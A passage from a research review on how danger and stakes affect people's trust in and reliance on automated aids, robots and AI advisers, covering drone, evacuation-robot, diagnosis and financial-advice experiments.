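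Thirty people received 50 dollars each before a seven-minute air defence game. Half stood to lose 10 dollars if they scored below a set standard, and the other half stood to lose 40. Enemy targets flew towards a no-fly zone. Each participant used four drones to protect one area, and an autonomous teammate used another four to protect the area next to it. Participants could also send their own drones into the teammate's area, and a higher percentage of these interventions indicated less reliance on the teammate.

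The scoring made each intervention a gamble on the teammate's ability. Participants earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in its own area, but only 30 if they destroyed it there themselves, and they lost 30 if it got through. If q is the chance that the teammate will succeed, leaving the enemy to it is worth the same as a successful intervention when

50q − 30(1 − q) = 30

which gives q = 0.75. The less dangerous orange enemies were worth half as much in each case, so the break-even point was the same. Someone who wanted the highest average score should have stepped in only when they thought the teammate had less than a 75% chance of success, and less often still if it meant neglecting their own area.

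None of this depends on whether 10 or 40 dollars is at stake, yet participants who could lose 40 dollars intervened more. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher, which would make sense if many of their interventions earned 30 points when the teammate would have earned 50. Shaw concludes that people in risky situations may rely on automation too little and make unnecessary work for themselves.

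That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in scores. More enemies got through in the teammate's area than in the participants' own, so the teammate did sometimes need help. The extra effort may also have been sensible for people who had four times as much to lose.

Shaw treats frequent interventions as a sign of low trust, but interventions measure reliance. People could have thought equally well of the teammate in both groups and still been less willing to risk 40 dollars on it, as the Berlin results would suggest. In both the money and the height experiments, people could protect themselves by doing more of the work, and they did so when a failure would have worse consequences for them.

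The dissertation's second study tested whether experience with the automation changes the effect of risk. Failures in training lowered trust more consistently than high risk did. In the Berlin experiment, trust in an aid that never failed grew over time. Together, these results suggest that trust depends more on what people have seen the automation do than on how dangerous the situation is. Satterfield considers early experience of failure useful for training operators to avoid complacency.

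Neither line of work has shown what happens when an aid fails at a great height after a long run of success. The Berlin researchers expect trust to collapse and perceived risk to jump in that case. If so, the effects of danger and of experience would no longer be separate, because a single error would both give people a reason to doubt the aid and remind them of the height.

It is also hard to tell which kind of experience matters, because people get to know the aid, the job and the danger together over a session. A 2024 article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* examines how trust develops with exposure to automation, familiarity and perceived risk, using a high-fidelity simulation of remotely operated aircraft. Researchers could use the virtual ramp to separate experience of the aid from experience of the danger. One group would first work at 70 metres without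 an aid, and another would work near the ground with one. Both would then use the aid at 70 metres. If getting used to danger makes people careless, the first group should check less from the start than the second. If the aid's record matters instead, the second group should check less.

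## Following a robot guide in a simulated fire

On the virtual ramp, danger made people check an aid that had never failed, but in a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people followed a robot that some of them had just seen lose its way. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report the experiment in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. Nobody in the experiment faced the same choice without a fire, and most participants said they trusted the robot. So, despite appearances, the experiment does not show that danger makes people rely on machines they do not trust. In the team's earlier virtual experiments, many people abandoned a robot after it failed, and more did so when the cover story involved danger.

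### Smoke in the corridor

Each participant followed the robot to a meeting room to read an article and answer questions about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers had told participants they were testing how well the robot could guide people. An experimenter controlled the robot behind the scenes. It either went straight to the meeting room or first moved in circles in another room.

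While participants read, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarms. When participants came out, the robot was directing them away from both the route they had taken in and a marked emergency exit.

All 26 participants in the main study followed the robot. Half of them had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. (Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen the mistake, which is wrong.)

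The researchers then tested worse failures on another 16 people. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room, and a researcher told participants it had broken down. In others it pointed to a dark room during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so 11 of the other 16 must have too.

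People therefore took some account of how the robot behaved. If the worse failures had made no difference, the chance that all five people who did not follow the robot would be among those 16 was about 1 in 200. But the 16 took part in separate exploratory studies, so they may have differed from the first 26 in other ways.

According to Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, most participants said afterwards that they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Several assumed that the fire was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many missed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot. When the researchers asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it.

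That answer is weak evidence of how much they had trusted the robot when they left the meeting room. Wagner and colleagues think participants inferred their answer from what they had just done. Even a good measure of trust taken before the alarm could not have predicted who would follow in the main study, because of the same ceiling effect as in Fink and colleagues' autonomous-vehicle experiment. The sample was also small. All 13 participants who had a bad tour followed the robot, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%, so the mistake could have deterred a fair number of people without the experiment detecting it.

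### Robots that failed in a maze

The team had expected participants to refuse because many people had done so online. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments in which people steered through a virtual maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or led people to the wrong corner and stopped. Participants did not know that it would behave the same way in both rounds.

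In the first experiment, people could earn a one-dollar bonus for leaving within 30 seconds, and it shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. In the second, they had to act as if they were in an emergency and would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

| | Bonus at stake | "Survival" at stake |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in round 1 | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it had failed | 70% | 50% |
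| Correlation of trust with use, round 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of trust with use, round 2 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The imaginary emergency lowered reliance from the start. Many participants said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. After a failure, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% in both experiments, but more people acted on their distrust in the emergency. Among those who did not say they trusted a robot that had failed, 20 of 36 used it again when a bonus was at stake, compared with about 10 of 38 in the emergency. Most of the 20 said they did so out of curiosity.

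Trust predicted use more closely when people imagined themselves in danger. This is some evidence that risk moderates the link, in the same direction as in the alarm experiment by Chancey and colleagues. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference in round 2, since the 95% intervals for the two correlations are roughly 0.24 to 0.58 and 0.64 to 0.83.

But the comparison is between two separate experiments, which differed in more than the story. The emergency robot had emergency signs and two arms that it waved to attract attention, while the other was a plain platform on wheels. In the first experiment, a robot that wandered for 90 seconds still found the exit, but in the second the round ended before it got there, which made the failure more obvious. The round 2 figures also leave out anyone who had refused to follow the robot in round 1, and the share who refused was twice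 as large in the emergency. Participants also reported their trust after each round, when they already knew how it had gone.

In round 1, before anyone had seen the robot at work, the correlations were nearly the same. If danger strengthens the link between trust and reliance in general, it should have done so in that round too. Danger may matter only when people have a reason to doubt the robot, or another difference between the experiments may have caused the change.

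In a third virtual experiment, a robot met participants at the entrance of an office building and led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route, before an emergency began. Wagner and colleagues report that trust and following both dropped considerably after the roundabout route. The physical experiment, with a staged fire, used the same sequence of events and had the opposite result.

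### Whether the danger made people follow

If danger causes people to rely on a robot they distrust, they should follow it less when nothing is wrong. The staged-fire experiment had no non-emergency condition for comparison. The researchers could have had the same robot direct people to the same back exit at the end of an ordinary session, without smoke or an alarm. If everyone had followed it then too, the fire would not explain why people followed the robot.

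Other experiments suggest that many people might have. Wagner and colleagues mention one in which participants threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. In another, people carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. In a third, a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. When it was disguised as a food delivery robot, about 80% of people who were alone let it in. Fifteen participants thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in.

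The book experiment offers a simple explanation for the different results in the physical and virtual fires. People may find it harder to ignore a robot in front of them than one on a screen, whether or not there is a fire.

The robot also had the experimenters' authority behind it. They had told participants to follow it to the meeting room and that they were testing how well it guided people, so walking away from it may have felt like leaving the experiment. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security expert Schneier (2016) wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. One of his readers suggested that the robot had stood in for whoever told participants to follow it. In Georgia Tech's announcement, the researchers speculated that the robot itself had become an authority figure. The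 two suggestions have different implications for real buildings, where a robot may look official but no experimenter has told anybody to obey it.

Another problem is that participants who thought the smoke was harmless were not taking a risk by following the robot. Wagner and colleagues note that people followed it whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This is slight evidence against the idea that danger made them follow, but the ceiling effect makes it inconclusive.

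Following the robot was also not obviously a mistake. A person who smells smoke does not know where the fire is, and may reasonably assume that a robot labeled "emergency" has better information. Exits can be blocked, which is one reason to build such robots. Circling in the wrong room was evidence of poor navigation, but the robot did eventually lead people to the meeting room.

### Too little time to decide

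Real emergencies combine danger with time pressure, and the two can have opposite effects on reliance. Let p be the chance that the robot is wrong, L the harm from following it the wrong way, and c the harm from stopping to check. If checking would reveal the error, it is worth doing when

pL > c

Danger that increases only L makes checking more attractive. This was the case on the virtual ramp, where people could study the readings at the control panel for as long as they liked before stepping out. In a burning building, delay is dangerous too. If a fire multiplies both L and c by 10, the decision stays the same, and if it increases c by a larger factor than L, people have good reason to check less. A person could therefore follow the robot without trusting it more than before, and without being especially willing to obey machines when in danger.

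Time pressure can also affect people who make no such calculation. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. They suggest that stress may focus attention on the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. They define a decision as involving trust only if the person has an alternative and recognises it. Participants who never noticed the exit sign and did not think of going back the way they had come would not meet that requirement, so their reliance on the robot may have had little to do with trust.

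The maze results are consistent with this explanation. Half the participants in the timed mazes abandoned a robot that had failed, but they chose whether to use it before the clock started. They expected time pressure but could take as long as they wanted to decide. In the staged fire, participants decided in a smoke-filled corridor with the alarm sounding.

None of these experiments varied danger and time pressure separately. Researchers could do so in the virtual office by describing the event as a fire or a routine drill, and giving people five seconds or a minute to choose a route. If time pressure makes people follow a robot they distrust, they should follow it when they have five seconds, even in a drill. If danger is the cause, they should still follow it in the fire when they have a minute.

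### Later evacuation experiments

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review by Wagner, reports "mixed results" from the team's physical tests of its virtual findings. Staged fires are hard to repeat, partly because word can spread through a university within days that the fire is fake. Wagner knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot with human evacuees, and about 12% of them followed it.

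In a later virtual experiment, a robot led participants to a meeting room, either correctly or with mistakes. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to take them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The robot either went with them all the way or only pointed them towards the next robot.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed a robot that pointed |
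|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

In the staged fire, the robot pointed and participants saw no crowd. In the closest virtual conditions, 27% and 19% of participants followed the robot, compared with 100% in the smoky corridor. This gap is hard to attribute to the robot's record, because it is just as wide for robots that had made no mistakes. The differences between a screen and a real corridor probably explain more of it. The crowd also had a larger effect than the robot's mistake, so tests of people alone with a robot may not predict how people behave in a full building. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more willing to go against the crowd when the robot explained its directions (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided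 Emergency Evacuation*).

Drawing on the original result, *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists the danger that people will blindly follow a faulty robot as one reason robots should keep out of evacuees' way instead of guiding them.

Wagner has since moved to virtual reality. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), written with Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a simulated shooting on a university campus. The design addresses several weaknesses of the staged fire. The robot first tells participants that they can go anywhere and use any exit they see. It makes two obvious navigation errors before the attack begins. In one condition it then switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. In the others it recommends hiding, and later tries to lead participants towards an exit near the gunman and away from exits that others have escaped through.

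Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in the earlier physical experiments, but do not give the share who follow the robot. Because all the groups face the same attack, the design can measure how much a robot changes what people do in danger. To measure how much danger changes their reliance on the robot, it would also need a group that gets the same bad directions without an attack.

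## Advice from AI systems when the stakes vary

People usually take advice from an AI system at a screen, with time to think. Researchers can raise the stakes without simulating physical danger, for example by paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that raised the stakes in similar ways found different effects on reliance. Financial incentives made people consult a chatbot less often, but a larger bonus and a deadlier disease made people follow a diagnostic aid's wrong advice more often.

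Few studies have tested whether stakes change how closely reliance follows trust. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since January 2025, and one of the wider web, found only one direct test, which showed no clear change. The searches did not cover medical databases such as PubMed, which may contain others.

### What people say they would let AI do

Earlier studies often examined which tasks people would hand to an algorithm at all. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported in 2019 that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on AI advice about personal and moral questions, still mentions this reluctance. But a subjective task isn't necessarily consequential. Choosing a film is subjective but trivial, while reading an X-ray is fairly objective and can decide whether someone lives. People who refuse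 an algorithm's advice on love may doubt that it understands love, whatever the stakes. Some newer experiments avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and varying the consequences of a mistake.

What people say about using AI may also differ from what they do with its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six papers published between 2021 and 2024 for evidence on both, and reports no new experiment. According to the review, only two of the six measured what people did with the advice, and only one varied risk.

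*Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024) compared advice from humans and from AI. According to a review by Fike and colleagues, high risk lowered trust in the AI relative to trust in the human, and affected stated trust more than reliance. In the virtual ramp study, danger instead made people check their aid more but left their trust about the same. Comparing effects on trust and reliance needs some care, because trust ratings and reliance choices have no common unit and the review gives no effect sizes. Neither finding addresses whether risk changes the link between trust and reliance.

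In the other paper that measured behaviour, researchers made an AI commit errors, and reliance fell less than trust did. A designer who saw only the trust ratings would have overestimated how many people had stopped following the system.

### Ten cents an answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured behaviour with money at stake. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some of them also had access to an AI's answers, which were nearly always wrong. The researchers chose the questions and the model for that reason, so that following the advice would be a mistake. (Stronger models got most of the questions right, so the error rate says little about AI in general.)

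In three of the experiments, a random half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These are small sums, but the basic payment was only 30 pence. The table gives results for participants who had AI advice, first for those with no money at stake and then for those with money at stake.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
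|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, with and without AI | 812 | 843 | 853 |
| How the advice appeared | On request | On request | Automatically |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | None needed |
| Questions answered correctly | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Questions declined | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |

Stakes therefore lowered reliance. Requests for advice fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in Study 2 and 0.4 in Study 3, where participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. People can ask for advice without following it, but Study 4 provides evidence on whether they followed it. Everyone in that study saw the AI's answer, so those who did better with money at stake must have overridden it more often.

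In Study 3, people still relied far too much on AI advice when money was at stake. They got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI advice got 27% right, declined to answer 41% and got 32% wrong, losing half a cent per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. Access to AI did not significantly weaken it in any of the three experiments. This test did not address whether risk changes the link between trust and reliance, because the researchers measured neither trust in the AI nor perceived risk. The experiments therefore support only the claim that risk changes reliance. In Study 2, the researchers also asked people how confident they were in their own answers. With AI available, average confidence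 was 76 out of 100 without stakes and 74 with them, so the people who risked money were almost as sure of their mostly wrong answers as the others.

### A made-up disease

Higher stakes had the opposite effect on reliance in an experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026). Fifty-two people looked at "X-rays" of imaginary creatures built from blocks and decided whether each was healthy or had a bone disease. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone and then, without being told they were the same creatures, diagnosed them again with suggestions from an AI, which was right about 28 of them. Unlike the film questions, this task gave participants no way to decline.

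For 24 of the participants, the disease was mild and a bonus of £1.50 depended on their accuracy. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, saw a warning on the screen, and could earn £4.50. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more critical of the AI. Under high stakes, participants took longer over each AI-assisted diagnosis (by 0.44 standard deviations), but they also made the same mistake as the AI more often (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). Because there were only two possible diagnoses, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong agreed with it, whether or not it had influenced them. A stricter measure includes only the creatures that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI then got wrong. The typical participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases under low stakes and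 33% under high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Trust did not differ reliably between the groups, and the median rating after the task was 3.38 in both. Stakes again appeared to change reliance without changing average trust, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. Johnson measured both trust and reliance in the same people but did not test whether trust predicted reliance, or whether it did so more strongly under high stakes.

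It is also uncertain whether the stakes caused the difference. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5. The high-stakes group's median could not have been higher, so the ratings are not evidence that this group felt more was at stake. The two bonuses also had different accuracy targets. Participants with the small bonus needed 75% accuracy for the full amount and got nothing below 60%, while those with the larger bonus needed 90% and got nothing below 75%.

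Those targets changed how much participants could earn by following the AI. During practice, participants saw the correct diagnoses and an AI that was right in 14 of 20 cases (70%). If the bonus shrank evenly between the two limits, someone who always followed such an AI could expect about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. People with the larger bonus therefore had less reason to copy the AI, which makes their behaviour more surprising. The 90% target may also have made them doubt their own judgement, even if the disease and the money had no effect.

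In *Raising the Stakes*, people with little at stake were more likely to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice from the AI when they took longer to decide. Taking one standard deviation longer multiplied their odds of doing so by 3.09. High stakes multiplied that figure by 0.32, giving 0.99, so extra time made practically no difference to people in the high-stakes group. The abstract goes further, reporting that this group deferred to wrong advice increasingly often the longer they took, but the published estimates show no sign of that increase.

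### How bad the AI's mistake is

Researchers can vary the stakes by changing how much harm the AI's error would do, rather than what participants could lose. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people viewed 14 images along with an AI's verdict on each. In half the conditions they played military operators looking for security risks, and in the other half they played social media moderators protecting children. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was either severe or mild, as rated by a separate group of 117 people.

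Each participant saw one of the 16 combinations and then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04 for this difference, but their test statistic, F(1, 348) = 4.28, implies only about 0.01. The timing of the mistake had a larger effect, with a partial eta squared of about 0.06 by the same calculation. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last. These participants rated their trust right after the false alarm, before they could see the AI give correct advice again, so the drop might not have lasted.

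This experiment comes closest to varying situational risk by using two settings, a military post and a social network, and the setting had no significant effect on average trust. The researchers still conclude that severe late errors do more damage when the stakes are high, because such errors significantly lowered trust in the military conditions but not in the social media ones. This takes the same shortcut as testing slopes separately, since the significant effects they list do not include a difference between the settings in how much severity or timing mattered.

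The severity of an error is also partly relational risk, like the swerves in Ebinger and colleagues' rainy drive. An AI that mistakes something harmless for a grave threat may seem to understand less than one that makes a milder mistake, so people could trust it less even if they didn't think about the consequences. Some participants clearly did think about them, and one remarked that the mistake could have ended lives. The experiment is relevant to the claim that risk changes trust, but it did not measure whether people acted on the AI's verdicts or how risky they found their role.

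### The one direct test of moderation

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested whether stakes change the link between trust and reliance, though they measured only the intention to rely. Each of 285 American adults read four short stories about someone facing a financial decision, along with a piece of advice. Low-stakes situations included choosing travel insurance or considering a laptop purchase while in debt, and high-stakes situations included planning long-term investments or holding too much of one company's stock.

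The advice was in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community, and some participants saw a label naming its source. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the advice in that person's place and whether they would feel comfortable following it. Kapadia and colleagues call the second rating intended reliance.

High stakes raised participants' concern that the advice was misleading or financially harmful by 0.44 standard deviations, so they evidently noticed the difference. High stakes also lowered trust by about 0.11 standard deviations and intended reliance by about 0.16. The researchers used one model to predict intended reliance from trust and five other judgements of the advice, and allowed the effect of each to vary with the stakes. They found no robust evidence that stakes changed any of the six effects.

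If stakes had a large effect, the researchers would probably have detected it, because a similar analysis detected a small effect of financial knowledge. Trust predicted intended reliance more strongly among people who knew more about finance, but the standardised slope of trust, about 0.6, rose by only 0.039 for each standard deviation of financial knowledge. The test for stakes was less focused, however, because it covered six effects at once.

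The study's weakness is that it measured trust and intended reliance with almost the same statement. People rated "I would trust this advice" and "I would feel comfortable following it" within moments of each other. Someone who gives the first a 6 will probably give the second a 6 too, whether the story is about a laptop or a pension. Together with the other judgements, trust accounted for 83% of the variation in intended reliance, which leaves little for the stakes to explain. The participants also lost nothing themselves, whatever happened to the people in the stories.

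Trust predicts behaviour much less closely than it predicts intentions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI's recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to an AI, and trust in its competence was the only kind of trust that predicted their reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. Neither result comes from an experiment on stakes, but both leave plenty of room for stakes to change the link between trust and behaviour, and an experiment on intentions could miss that effect.

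If the correlation between trust and following advice rose from 0.425 under low stakes to 0.6 under high stakes, researchers would need about 280 people at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is roughly ten times as many as Johnson had.

### When trust changes perceived risk

Researchers could ask people how risky a decision feels, instead of manipulating the stakes, and use the answers as the moderator. But trust may itself affect those answers. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), which reports a large experiment on financial advice, shows how closely trust and perceived risk can be connected.

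In the experiment, 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the chatbot's picture (a person or a computer), its name ("David" or a code), and its writing style (human or machine-like). Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The trust questionnaire distinguished cognitive trust, or trust in the chatbot's competence, from affective trust, or trust in its warmth and goodwill.

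The human-like designs made the chatbot seem slightly more human, accounting for 1.6% of the variation in that impression, but they had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Trust was related only to participants' own impressions, and those who found the chatbot more human trusted it more. Participants with more cognitive trust thought its recommendation less risky. Affective trust did not lower perceived risk and, if anything, went with slightly higher perceived risk after controlling for cognitive trust. These results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that human-likeness indirectly lowered perceived risk by raising both kinds of trust.

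A comparison of two of their models shows the size of the part that cognitive trust may play. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.084 points more perceived risk. Among people with the same cognitive trust, the figure was 0.154. The path through cognitive trust is therefore worth

0.084 − 0.154 = −0.07

points on a scale from 1 to 7. So a chatbot that seemed more human went with slightly higher perceived risk overall, and cognitive trust offset only part of the increase.

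The experiment doesn't show that trust caused the lower perceived risk. Reani and colleagues assigned the designs at random, but the designs did not change trust, so the evidence is only a correlation between participants' answers about trust and risk. Perceived risk could also have affected trust, since someone who considers the recommended investment reckless has good reason to doubt the adviser. The researchers did not vary the amount of money involved or record whether anyone would invest, so their results are relevant only to the claim that trust changes perceived risk.

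Some questionnaires also make trust and perceived risk overlap. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025), 70 people watched videos of automated cars after being told that such cars were dangerous, that they were safe, or nothing about risk. This information did not significantly predict trust, but errors by the car did. One of the six items on the trust scale was about risk, so anyone who found the ride risky automatically got a lower trust score.

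If trust lowers perceived risk, a regression can find moderation where there is none. As an invented example, suppose that reliance depends on trust alone but rises more steeply at higher levels of trust, so that people follow the aid on 2T² per cent of trials, where T runs from 1 to 7. Suppose also that trust determines how risky the decision feels, so that perceived risk is K = 8 − T. Then T² = 8T − TK, and

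R = 2T² = 16T − 2TK

This has the form of a moderation equation, with a b3 of −2. Perceived risk has no effect on reliance in this example, and the product term only reflects the curve. But a researcher who fitted the equation would conclude that each point of trust adds 14 percentage points of reliance when perceived risk is 1 and only 2 when it is 7. Real ratings would follow the formula much less closely, which would weaken the apparent moderation but not necessarily remove it.

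Holding perceived risk constant can also hide part of trust's effect on reliance. If people follow an aid because trusting it makes the decision feel safe, comparing only people who feel equally safe removes that part of the effect. Pearson and colleagues did not manipulate risk in their convoy experiment, so both problems would affect a reanalysis of it.

Random assignment ensures that the stakes don't depend on how much a participant trusts the AI. For example, a coin toss can decide whether the participant could lose 10 cents or 10 dollars. Participants should rate their trust before they learn the stakes, because the stakes may change it. Researchers can still ask about perceived risk to check that the higher stakes felt higher, but the answers shouldn't replace the assigned stakes.

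The film questions could become such a test with few changes. Participants could try some practice questions with the AI and rate their trust in it before anyone mentions money. The AI would have to be more accurate than it was, or nearly everyone might distrust it by the end of the practice. The experiment would also have to be somewhat larger, because Studies 2 to 4 each had only about 210 people who got AI advice at each level of stakes.

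## Why risk raises reliance in some cases and lowers it in others

When more was at stake, people consulted a chatbot less often but copied a diagnostic aid's mistakes more often. Results from the other experiments conflict in similar ways. In the table, the cautious option is whatever participants could do to protect themselves from a bad outcome. "No data" means the researchers did not measure something, "no test" means they had measurements but reported no test of the relation, and "unclear" means published summaries don't give the result.

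| Case | Source of the risk | Cautious option | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight alarm (Chancey and colleagues) | Threat of a longer session | Answer alarms, watch gauges | Unclear | Unclear | Trust carried an effect only under threat; no test of the difference |
| Later alarm experiment (2020) | Threat of a longer session | Answer alarms, watch gauges | Little change | No substantial change | No test |
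| Rainy drive (Ebinger and colleagues) | Rain, swerves, pay | Watch the road, take over | Lower | Lower | No test |
| Foggy drive (Azevedo-Sa and colleagues) | Fog | Watch the road | No clear change | Unclear | Weaker for monitoring |
| Route planner (Perkins and colleagues) | Described hazards | Plan the route oneself | No data | Lower | No data |
| Convoy (Lyons and Stokes) | Described attacks | Take the route with fewest past attacks | No data | Lower for the human adviser | No data |
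| Convoy (Pearson and colleagues) | Students' own ratings | Take the route with fewest past attacks | Higher for the officer only | Not analysed in this paper; no clear difference in a second paper on the experiment | No test |
| Delivery game (Liehner and colleagues) | People in the way | Use the human worker | No data | Lower | No test |
| Virtual ramp | Height | Open the readings | No clear change | Lower with a full diagnosis | No test |
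| Virtual ramp, reliability varied (Hösterey) | Height | Open the readings | Unclear | Unclear | Trust carried an effect only under risk, on one measure |
| Drones (Shaw) | 40 dollars instead of 10 | Intervene | No consistent change | Lower | No test |
| Robot in a maze (Robinette and colleagues) | "Survival" instead of a bonus | Find the exit alone | Same fall after a failure | Lower | Same in round 1, stronger in round 2 |
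| Robot in a staged fire | Smoke for everyone | Use a known exit | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison |
| Film questions (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 10 cents an answer | Answer alone or decline | No data | Lower | No data |
| Made-up disease (Johnson) | Deadlier disease, larger bonus | None | No clear difference | Higher when the AI was wrong | No test |
| Financial advice (Kapadia and colleagues) | Described decisions | Ignore the advice | Slightly lower | Slightly lower (intentions) | No clear change |

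Reliance fell in nine of these 16 cases. In all nine, the cautious option was to do something other than follow the aid, such as reading the instruments or declining to answer, so danger gave people a reason to rely on the aid less. When following the aid is the cautious option, as with an alarm or a navigation system that leads drivers off a blocked motorway, danger should raise reliance. Reliance rose in only one case, the diagnosis of a made-up disease, and the evidence there was weak. The people in that case had no cautious option, because they had to choose between two diagnoses and either could be wrong.

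Only five rows have results in the last column. The link between trust and reliance seemed stronger under risk in three of them, weaker in one and about the same in one. Pearson and colleagues suggested in 2016 that researchers measure trust and reliance in the same study. Researchers did so in several later experiments but didn't compare the link at different levels of risk.

Three decision rules help show what to expect in each kind of situation. They describe what people would do if they wanted to minimize their expected losses, but no experiment in the table tested them.

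### When to check an aid

Suppose a person believes that an aid is right with probability p. (In the discussion of the robot guide, p was the chance that the robot was wrong.) An error she doesn't catch costs her L, while a check costs c and catches every error. If she acts without checking, she expects to lose (1 − p)L. If she checks, she loses c. She should therefore check when

(1 − p)L > c

Her doubts about the aid affect only 1 − p, and the circumstances affect L. This roughly matches Stuck and colleagues' distinction between relational and situational risk.

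Suppose a person loses 1 unit by checking the aid and L units by missing one of its errors, and that beliefs about the aid's accuracy within a group range from 0.60 to 0.99. At L = 2, even the most sceptical member expects to lose only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units by not checking, so nobody checks. At L = 10, only members who put the aid's accuracy below 0.90 check. At L = 1,000, even the most trusting member expects to lose 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units by not checking, so everyone checks.

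If beliefs are spread evenly across the group, the rule also gives the correlation between a person's belief and whether they rely on the aid without checking.

| Stakes (L) | People who check | Correlation of believed accuracy with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | None, as everyone relies |
| 3 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 77% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 100% | None, as everyone checks |

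Reliance falls steadily as the stakes rise, but its link with belief strengthens and then weakens. This suggests the hypothesis that trust matters most at middling stakes, where some people trust the automation enough to skip the check and others do not. The theory of Mayer and colleagues, in which people rely only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, implies a curve of the same shape. Under the checking rule, the position of the curve depends on the ratio of L to c. In this group, differences in belief lead to different choices about checking when L is between 2.5 and 100. If c were 10 instead of 1, the range would be 25 to 1,000, so the same stakes may be middling when a check takes a quick glance but low when it takes an hour.

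The numbers in the table are based on believed accuracy instead of trust, and the two were only weakly correlated in the simulated chemical plant. A trust questionnaire would therefore predict reliance less well than the table suggests, even at the point on the curve where prediction is best.

Many checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share k of them, it is worth making when k(1 − p)L > c. Halving k has the same effect as halving the stakes, L, which matters for interpreting the fog experiment.

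### When to answer an alarm

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), analyses how people should respond to warnings. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit system that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can cause the engine to fail. Let q be the probability, in the pilot's view, that a warning is true. Ignoring real ice costs her L, and responding costs a. She should respond when

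qL > a

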